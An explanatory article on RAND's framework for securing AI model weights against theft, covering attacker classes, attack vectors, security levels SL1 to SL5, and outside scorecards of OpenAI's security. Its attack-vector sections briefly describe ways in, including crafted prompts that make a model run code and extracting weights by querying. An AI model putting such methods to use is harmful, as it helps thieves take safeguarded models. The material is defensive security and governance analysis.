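# OpenAI's security level on the RAND scale: the report and the outside ratings

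## Who might steal an AI model, according to the RAND report?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone with the weights, the model's design and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights of its strongest models secret and sells access to those models over the internet, as its main American competitors do. This lets the company refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures do not work against a thief who has copied the weights and runs the model on other machines. The thief can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developers trained into it.

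*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for rating how well a company guards its model weights. It divides attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each would probably stop. A claim about OpenAI's level is therefore a claim about which attackers OpenAI could keep out.

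### Why weights

Much of the case for concentrating on weights is that stealing them lets a thief avoid the cost of training a model and pay only to run it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to the estimate RAND used. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that developers fix before training begins, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

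Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees have to know it. Developers collect much of their training data from public sources, so they never had exclusive control of it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, and most people who work with them don't need full read access.

Two capable models had already leaked when the report came out: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, treats neither leak as very significant in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Meta gave Llama to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral had been sharing its model with clients quite freely. The report is about weights that their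 owner is seriously trying to protect.

The RAND report does not cover tampering with a model, misuse through the ordinary paid service, what a company should do after a theft, or the theft of source code, training data or architecture. It also excludes models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

RAND returned to one of these gaps in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which applies the same five classes of attacker to the know-how behind AI models. This know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some of it more strategically valuable than any single model. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards,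 if the thief has the computing power and staff to use it. A company that guards its weights very well could still lose a great deal this way, and its rating on the 2024 scale would not change.

### How the team worked

Nevo's team had six members, five at RAND and one, Dan Lahav, at the company Pattern Labs. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work.

The RAND report relies mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at companies developing frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, and eight of those fourteen worked in information security. Four more were independent but had previously worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats, meaning theft by people with legitimate access. More than half of the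 experts had therefore worked in the industry that outsiders now grade on this scale. That was probably hard to avoid, since few other people know how AI companies store their weights, but it is relevant when a company cites the scale in its own favour.

The team also drew on academic papers, government documents, security companies' reports and press coverage. From these and the interviews, it compiled a list of attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights. The list includes a vector if the team found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

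The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. The authors showed them draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the authors encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations, so the same organisation can appear in more than one. For instance, a capable hacker group's low-priority job belongs in OC2, even if the group's best work would rank higher. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

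OC1 covers amateur attempts. The reference case is one person with limited professional knowledge of security who spends several days and up to $1,000, starting with no equipment in place and no access to the company. The category includes hobbyist hackers and more skilled ones who try the same attack on everyone and hope it works somewhere.

At OC2, the lone attacker is a competent professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some attack infrastructure of their own, but still starts without access to the company. Many freelance criminal hackers work at this level.

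OC3 is unusual because it combines two very different threats. One is a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and major infrastructure, such as a well-known ransomware gang or an industrial espionage outfit. The other is an insider, perhaps a disgruntled senior researcher, who has much less money and hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same. Nevo adds, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that both can get past a first line of defence, because the gang may know of software flaws that nobody else has found and the insider already has access.

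He also illustrates the risk from insiders with a hypothetical company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 per cent sure of each one's loyalty. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of a leak.

Serious state operations begin at OC4. An operation at this level involves about 100people, including hackers, spies and specialists in physical break-ins, working for a year with up to $10 million. They also have advantages that money alone can't buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Many foreign intelligence agencies operate at this level. It is the highest level most countries can reach, according to Nevo, but the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year.

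OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each involves around 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, techniques years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure that took decades to build. Nevo compares OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces.

An attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so a company that can hold off an ordinary state operation is still far from being able to hold off a top-priority one.

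### Thirty-eight ways in

The RAND report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories, with 15 vectors in total, are what most people would call hacking. Attackers can run their own code on the company's machines, often by using a zero-day, a software flaw the defender doesn't yet know about. They can obtain an employee's password or other credentials. They can also break the system that controls access, or avoid it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded machine.

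Five vectors apply only to AI systems. Attackers can exploit flaws in machine-learning software, and a hostile supplier can plant more. A cleverly written prompt can make some models run code they should not. An attacker can also send a model many questions and use the answers to calculate its weights or train an imitation.

The other 18 vectors involve suppliers, people, physical access to machines, and eavesdropping or reaching disconnected networks. Appendix A of RAND's report gives past cases for most of them. The best known is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers whom investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and hid a back door in its regular updates. Some 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates. The attackers then singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and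 the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months.

Other cases needed far less technical skill. At the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, thieves posing as overnight janitors attached devices that recorded employees' keystrokes in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied for it from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. According to the report, AI companies are obviously open to similar recruitment. A recruiter can pose as anyone, so one might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft will slow it down.

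### How feasible is each attack?

The analysis centres on a table that scores every vector for every class from 1 to 5. Each score represents a range for the chance of success: 1 means up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. One vector from each category shows the range of scores.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
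|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Code flaws in the control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing security altogether (3) | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific (5) | Training an imitation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
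| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching disconnected networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An amateur has at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and using an individual zero-day, and a lone professional has 20 to 40 per cent. The chance jumps to 60 to 80 per cent at OC3, and market prices may explain why. A single zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so the cheapest would use up the whole OC2 budget, while an OC3 team could afford several of the cheaper ones or look for its own. Both state classes score 5, so this row doesn't separate them. The scores do differ in a neighbouring row, on access to zero-days in large numbers, where they run 1, 1, 2, 4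 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. That difference matters a great deal to a defender, because three layers of protection that may stop an attacker with two unknown flaws may fail against one with fifty.

In RAND's table, amateurs score above 1 on only ten of the 38 vectors. OC5 operations score above 1 on every vector and score 5 on twenty. RAND counts eight vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to states, though the printed table has nine. These include armed break-ins and placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

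The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic, widely available protection, so they do not give the odds of stealing from OpenAI. An attack counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, though several steps may remain. Each score also covers a single operation against a single target. If one attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. Each score reflects whichever member of a class is best at that particular attack, so the OC3 column describes a mix of gang and insider that no real attacker quite matches.

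The averaging also hides disagreement among the experts. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the authors settled on a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and the table doesn't show the spread around it. A 3 could mean that everyone thought the odds were about even, or that half the experts thought the attack easy and the other half thought it impossible. Expert opinion on calculating a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, but the printed scores are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

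According to RAND, the experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 can do. They disagreed widely about physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers and human spying, and about OC4 and OC5 generally. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that nobody knew. The lower half of the scale is therefore much more reliable than the upper half, and a claim that a company could resist a state deserves more doubt than a claim that it could resist a criminal. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, if anything, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

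Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that expert opinion ranged from the view that standard industry practice already protects a company against the most capable states to the view that nothing physically possible would. He thinks known attacks have plainly refuted the first view. He calls the second a slight overstatement, because states are known to have wanted some secrets that they did not get.

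## What must a company do to reach each security level?

Each security level is the protection a company needs against one of five attacker classes, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the strongest states at SL5. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the matching class, but puts no percentage on "likely". Its wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of those top-priority operations. Like the scores for individual attacks, the definitions cover single operations, so a company can meet a level and still be breached by repeated attempts.

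RAND gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates a system needs at minimum to reach that level. The team built the lists from its table of attacks. A measure that defends against a particular attack goes in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20 per cent chance of carrying out that attack. The team then adjusted the lists over several rounds with its experts. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

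The 2024 report does not rate OpenAI or any other named company, so any claim that OpenAI is at a particular level is someone else's judgement. The report says only that, according to many of its experts, many organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially the lower-level ones.

| Level | Main measures added | Independent layers of defence | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular updates, standard commercial security products | None specified | Possibly one person |
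| SL2 | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | None specified | Qualified people on call at all hours |
| SL3 | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights, an insider threat programme, well-funded outside attack tests | 2 | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage, limits enforced in hardware, protection of weights while in use, vetting of investors | 4 | About 100 people or more |
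| SL5 | Complete network isolation or purpose-built secure devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system | 8 | Adds a dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if any layer fails. The staffing figures are rougher. In a company with more than 2,000 employees, the 5 per cent rule at SL3 requires more people than RAND's figure for SL4.

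A company meets much of SL1 by using a large cloud provider and modern commercial products. SL2 mostly requires applying good industry practice everywhere. RAND's experts largely agreed on what both levels require. The main gap at SL2 is that its benchmark is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### From SL2 to SL3

At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights. Researchers may copy them to other servers inside the company, as long as the same rules cover the copies. At SL3, even people with permission to work on the weights cannot read them directly. The company must keep them in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do not run any less secure software, and staff may reach them only through an interface that makes copying hard.

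RAND suggests three kinds of interface. In the first, staff can use only functions that the security team has checked. Unsafe functions can be hard to spot. For example, a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times can get the whole model. In the second, researchers can run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave. In the third, they work freely on an isolated machine in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

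The benchmark allows 100 people to use the second kind of interface and 50 to use the third. Only 20 may be able to copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. The restrictions also make research harder. Popular tools for debugging models, or for studying what happens inside them, give users full access to the weights, so the usual ways of using these tools do not meet the benchmark.

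SL3 also requires closer checks on staff. The company runs background checks on every employee and screens those with access to weights every six months. At least two people approve each change to sensitive code. Employees learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites an American defence department study of employees convicted of taking secrets. The study found that in almost 40 per cent of cases, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

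At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints separate the machines from any public space. Guards might search for intruders every hour and for hidden devices every month.

An SL2 company has an accredited outside firm review its system and try to break in. At SL3, the outside testers are an elite, well-funded team, and the company gives them the system's design and code and an employee's login so they can act as a dishonest insider. The results of such a test would be much better evidence of a company's level than a list of its policies.

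### How much does a slow connection help?

The second kind of interface relies on the size of the weights. A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second could copy a one-terabyte model over a weekend, in about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take about 116 days, so the company would have much longer to notice the theft.

RAND suggests much tighter limits. Its example for SL3 limits total output each year to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that averages about 320 bytes a second, and a full copy would take at least a century. At SL4, a limit of this kind covers every connection to the weights. RAND suggests 5 per cent a year, and the company enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more data.

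But a thief may not need the whole file. Models still work decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file, which would reduce the 116 days to less than 12.

A thief may also control more than one account. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months to copy a one-terabyte model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20. Together, the quotas would allow 60 per cent of the model to be copied each year, so RAND's examples are inconsistent for a model of this size.

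Limiting how fast data can leave a system is most useful when the model is huge and its legitimate output is small. It doesn't stop a thief from carrying off a disk or finding another copy that the limit doesn't cover. It also doesn't stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, which take up far less space than the weights.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the idea. Some called it an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to that work. A popular chatbot shows why legitimate work could suffer. Five per cent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 8 billion English words. Shared among 100 million users, that is about 80 words each per year, so the company would need a great many separate installations.

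### From SL3 to SL4

SL3 still relies on software and ordinary computers. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts either for the most critical protections, because a state may know of flaws in them that nobody else has found. The company has to build those protections into hardware instead.

The weights sit in a protected setup that is physically separate from everything else and can be anything from one machine to a whole data centre. Requests and answers pass through simple, specialised chips that cannot run other programs. Monitoring records leave over one-way links, so an intruder cannot edit them afterwards. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours. Without that delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight.

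SL4 also calls for confidential computing, processing data inside an area of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip decrypts the weights only there, runs code that auditors have checked, and releases only the model's answer. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. But in mid-2024, the versions for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical attack.

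The demands on people go well beyond those of SL3. No single person or pair can enter the protected area without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near it. Staff with direct access to the weights are subject to a scheme like the US military's for people who handle nuclear weapons. The company vets its investors in case one presses it to weaken its security. The security team can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

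The outside testers now need a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Test software inside the protected setup keeps trying to copy itself out to the internet, to check that it can't.

RAND suspects that the standard service from cloud providers cannot meet these requirements, which would be a serious obstacle for any AI company that rents its computers. Experts also agreed less about this benchmark. They disagreed about the details of SL3, but were as divided over SL4 and SL5 as they were about what states can do. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity the most.

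### How far away are SL4 and SL5?

At SL5, the company must keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when it uses them to serve customers. To serve customers, it would need a tamperproof device that holds the weights and can output the model's answers but not the weights themselves. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

In its chapters on the security levels, RAND warns that some of the work for SL5 may take years, but it doesn't estimate how many years SL4 or SL5 would take. RAND says companies will probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the SL5 measures, for example to identify trustworthy hardware suppliers. Government has a smaller role at SL4, though counterintelligence agencies could help vet staff. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before they invest in the next,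 but a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest parts early.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, has taken up that last point. It brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, is among those thanked in the draft, but this does not imply Stuckey's endorsement and is not evidence of OpenAI's current level.

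The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive models are kept in "weight enclaves", each at a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. They say it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

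Outsiders could not use a model on this network over the internet, so the design would not suit OpenAI's main business of selling access. The draft is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The draft also covers more than the 2024 report did, including research software and sabotage.

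Some obstacles are outside a company's control. Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to keep the weights private, and that commercial chip security generally ignores physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's spies without new legal powers or other government help.

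Later RAND work reaches similar conclusions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the lower-level protections for their know-how, but that the top two levels might require government support. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what mattered most. A national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamperproof module for weights eighth. The paper describes state threats as too much for any single company to handle.

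Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh on that list. Gekker and colleagues have a stake in this item because three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also employed a co-author of the 2024 report. The authors disclose this, and RAND told the paper's reviewers to look for signs of bias.

There is less agreement about what governments should do. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) study seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and compare four options for AI. They judge that government-enforced standards offer the best protection against state attackers but burden companies most. Self-regulation, even with government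 help, would probably leave security uneven across the industry.

### Can a checklist show that a company is secure?

RAND accepts that a company could adopt every measure on a list and still leave attackers a way in. It says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that checking real systems against them is difficult and even controversial. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since excellent software security is no help if an employee takes a bribe. The lists also contain mistakes, such as an SL5 item that specifies a case meeting "Security Level 6" of a federal standard that has only four levels.

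RAND makes fairly modest claims for the benchmarks. They give companies and governments a common starting point and can reveal when a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, though a company might reach the same goal by different means. The benchmarks are better for ruling a level out than for confirming it. A company that lets hundreds of employees read its weights directly is very probably below SL3, but even if a company has every measure on the SL3 list, an outsider still needs to know how well each one works.

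The other common objection is that no system is safe from a determined state. RAND partly concedes this by using the phrase "could plausibly be claimed" for SL5, which is far from a guarantee. Nevo replies that states have failed to get some secrets. That is a reason to think strong protection is possible, but it doesn't show that the SL5 list would provide it. No company has built an SL5 system, so nobody has been able to test one. RAND adds that companies face a harder task than its report implies if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them at home.

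### Use in company policies and European rules

RAND designed the levels partly for companies' safety frameworks, the policies that tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finds most of them set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When RAND's report came out, these policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

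Google DeepMind has used the scale most directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind presents these as minimum levels for the whole field, so they don't show how secure its own systems are.

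The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to name the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, a group close to OC3, the RAND attacker category that SL3 aims to stop.

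## How do AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and other scorecards rate OpenAI's security?

AI Lab Watch (2025) gave OpenAI 0 per cent for preparing to keep out the most capable attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gave it 40 per cent for the security measures it describes and 5 per cent for the security targets it sets. Both scorecards rely on what companies publish, so none of these scores is a level on RAND's scale. Broader scorecards have given OpenAI overall marks from a C to 83 per cent, but most of what they grade is unrelated to theft.

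### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as having no funding and no ties to any organisation. He lists actions that would make AI companies safer, looks for public evidence that companies have taken them, and converts the results into percentages.

The 2024 version had a category for security, and some readers thought it gave higher scores to companies with weaker security. Large technology companies have spent years protecting cloud services, while Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger. In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, one reader wrote that Google had better information security than either of them. Stein-Perlman shared that impression, but said the quality of a company's security was hard to measure with objective criteria and public information. Another comment mentioned that Google's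 staff use hardware login keys, while staff at other companies did not reliably use them, but its writer was also unsure what a good checklist would look like.

Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the whole scorecard, as he announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Under the new security category, companies should prepare to protect their weights and code, even from top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. RAND describes its highest class of attacker in similar terms, so the target is roughly SL5.

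In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent in this category and Anthropic 3. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek all scored 0. The category makes up 12 per cent of the total. OpenAI's overall score was 17 per cent, behind Anthropic's 27 and Google DeepMind's 21. The security scores were too low to affect this ranking. Matching Google DeepMind on security would have added only 0.6 of a point to OpenAI's total, but full marks would have raised it to about 29 per cent and put OpenAI first.

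OpenAI's zero means that Stein-Perlman found no public evidence of preparation that earned credit, not that OpenAI leaves its weights unguarded. A companion post on AI Lab Watch accepts that strong security was not yet necessary, but argues that a company can't just switch to SL5 when the need arises. According to the post, companies' published policies planned only SL3 or SL4 security for powerful AI, which is far too little, and companies would probably not follow even those policies. If a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the model's developer can't slow down for safety without falling behind.

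Stein-Perlman also looked at weaker attackers. Until mid-2025, AI companies said that their models had no dangerous capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. A company with such a model has to stop extremists from misusing its paid service and from stealing the weights. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that some companies were not even claiming to be secure against hacker groups, which corresponds to SL3 on RAND's scale.

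The scorecard is out of date because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he said he might return or hand it to someone else. By then, several other scores had moved by a few points since July, but none of the security scores had changed. He called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When readers asked why he published so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. The zeros suggest that little preparation was visible in 2025, but the gap between Anthropic's 3 per cent and Google DeepMind's 5 per cent is too small to mean much.

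### SaferAI

SaferAI is a non-profit that compares AI companies' risk management with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025, in which Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

The later paper by Stelling and colleagues covers twelve companies that had published safety frameworks. Anthropic scores highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scores lowest with 8. The median is 18.

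SaferAI's 2024 ratings are not directly comparable with the July 2025 ones. In 2024 SaferAI considered everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the paper, the raters looked only at the frameworks, because these are lasting commitments and because including other material would favor companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in 2024, but the change of method may explain part of the drop.

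The raters score each of 65 criteria from 0 to 100 per cent. They give a firm promise a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher makes the first assessment and two others check it.

Two groups of criteria deal directly with security. Security measures, which the paper calls "containment measures", are what a company says it will do to prevent theft. Security targets, which the paper calls "containment indicators", are how secure the company says it must be once a model reaches a given level of capability. The table shows the scores for both groups beside the AI Lab Watch scores from July 2025, all in per cent.

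| Company | AI Lab Watch: overall | AI Lab Watch: preparing for extreme security | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: security measures | Stelling and colleagues: security targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 | 3 | 34 | 40 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0 | 33 | 40 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 21 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 63 |
| Meta | 5 | 0 | 21 | 10 | 38 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 0 | 18 | 49 | 25 |
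| xAI | 3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 13 |

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. It describes the security measures for High models in detail and requires independent security audits for them. It gives no such detail for Critical models, which would need the most protection, so OpenAI scores 40 per cent for measures. OpenAI also does not state how much security would be enough, so it scores 5 per cent for targets, the average of 10 per cent for targets described in words and 0 per cent for measurable ones.

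Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind is stronger on targets than on measures. It earns 63 per cent for targets because it gives reasons for the RAND level it recommends at each capability threshold. For example, it argues that someone who stole a model good at AI research could use it to build even more powerful ones. It says less than OpenAI about the measures it would take.

Amazon scores highest for measures, at 74 per cent. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and lists the encryption standards Amazon uses. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scores 90 per cent for stating its security targets and comes third overall with 24 per cent. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

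### How much does security count in SaferAI's total?

Security makes up only about 6 per cent of the total rating, which has four equally weighted parts. Security measures are 35 per cent of half of one part, or about 4.4 per cent of the total. Security targets are 35 per cent of 30 per cent of 65 per cent of another part, or about 1.7 per cent of the total.

OpenAI therefore gets only about 1.8 of its 33 points from security. It would score about 31 per cent with zero on both items, still second and well ahead of G42, and about 37 per cent with full marks on both. If it wrote as much about its measures as Amazon does, it would gain 1.5 points, probably enough to overtake Anthropic.

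Such a small change is weak evidence of which company is safer. The paper gives both 54 and 51 per cent as the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller than the gap between those two figures.

### Other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has experts grade companies from A to F. In the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a C equals 2.0 points and a B equals 3.0. None of the nine companies scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic had 2.66 points, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01.

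Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. The institute's scorecard is the most recent, but its overall grades cover far more than security. The Winter 2025 edition had 33 indicators in six areas. A company could improve its grade without making its weights any harder to steal, so OpenAI's C can't be translated into a RAND level.

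Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models rates how much companies disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI item by item, and OpenAI reportedly received full marks for disclosing its measures against model theft. Vague answers can score 0, as OpenAI's did when it said that it acquired training data from public information, partners, users and trainers. Full marks on theft therefore suggest that OpenAI disclosed something fairly specific, but they don't measure whether its protections would prevent theft.

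Researchers have also scored 16 companies on whether they kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. They used 30 indicators covering eight commitments, and relied on public information up to the end of 2024. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but that figure covers all eight commitments, so it isn't a security score. On the security of model weights, the 16 companies averaged 17 per cent.

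An earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, judged OpenAI's security controls "slightly less good than other labs", though it gave the company 74 per cent for its safety policies and called its research excellent. The scorecard came out before OpenAI published its safety framework, so its verdict is much too old to describe the company now.

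### Why do the scores differ so much?

OpenAI can rank first on one scorecard and score zero on another because the raters use very different standards. The White House scorecard tested companies against their own promises. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard they call aspirational, taken from industries with decades of experience managing risk. In AI Lab Watch's security category, Stein-Perlman scored companies on protection against attackers that RAND thought no company could reliably keep out in 2024. By that standard, a company with good ordinary security could still score close to zero.

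Some raters reward disclosure and others preparation, so OpenAI's reported full marks from Stanford don't contradict its zero from AI Lab Watch. A company can describe its defences clearly even if they fall far short of SL5.

The scores also depend on which documents each scorecard considers. SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta only 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 21. Stelling and colleagues say they count only explicit commitments in the frameworks. Meta's framework contains more commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's often leaves room for discretion. AI Lab Watch also counts safety research, where Google DeepMind scored 56 per cent and Meta 28.

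### Does rating public documents punish secrecy?

A company might have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed description could show an attacker where to start. A rater who sees only public documents may then give a low score to a company that is being careful. Stein-Perlman's exchange about Google suggests this can happen, because he thought Google's security was probably better than his criteria could show.

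A scorecard can also overrate a company that promises a great deal and doesn't follow through. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with strong but poorly documented practices and overrate companies that don't keep their promises. They also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get credit for an audit even if it hired a weak auditor.

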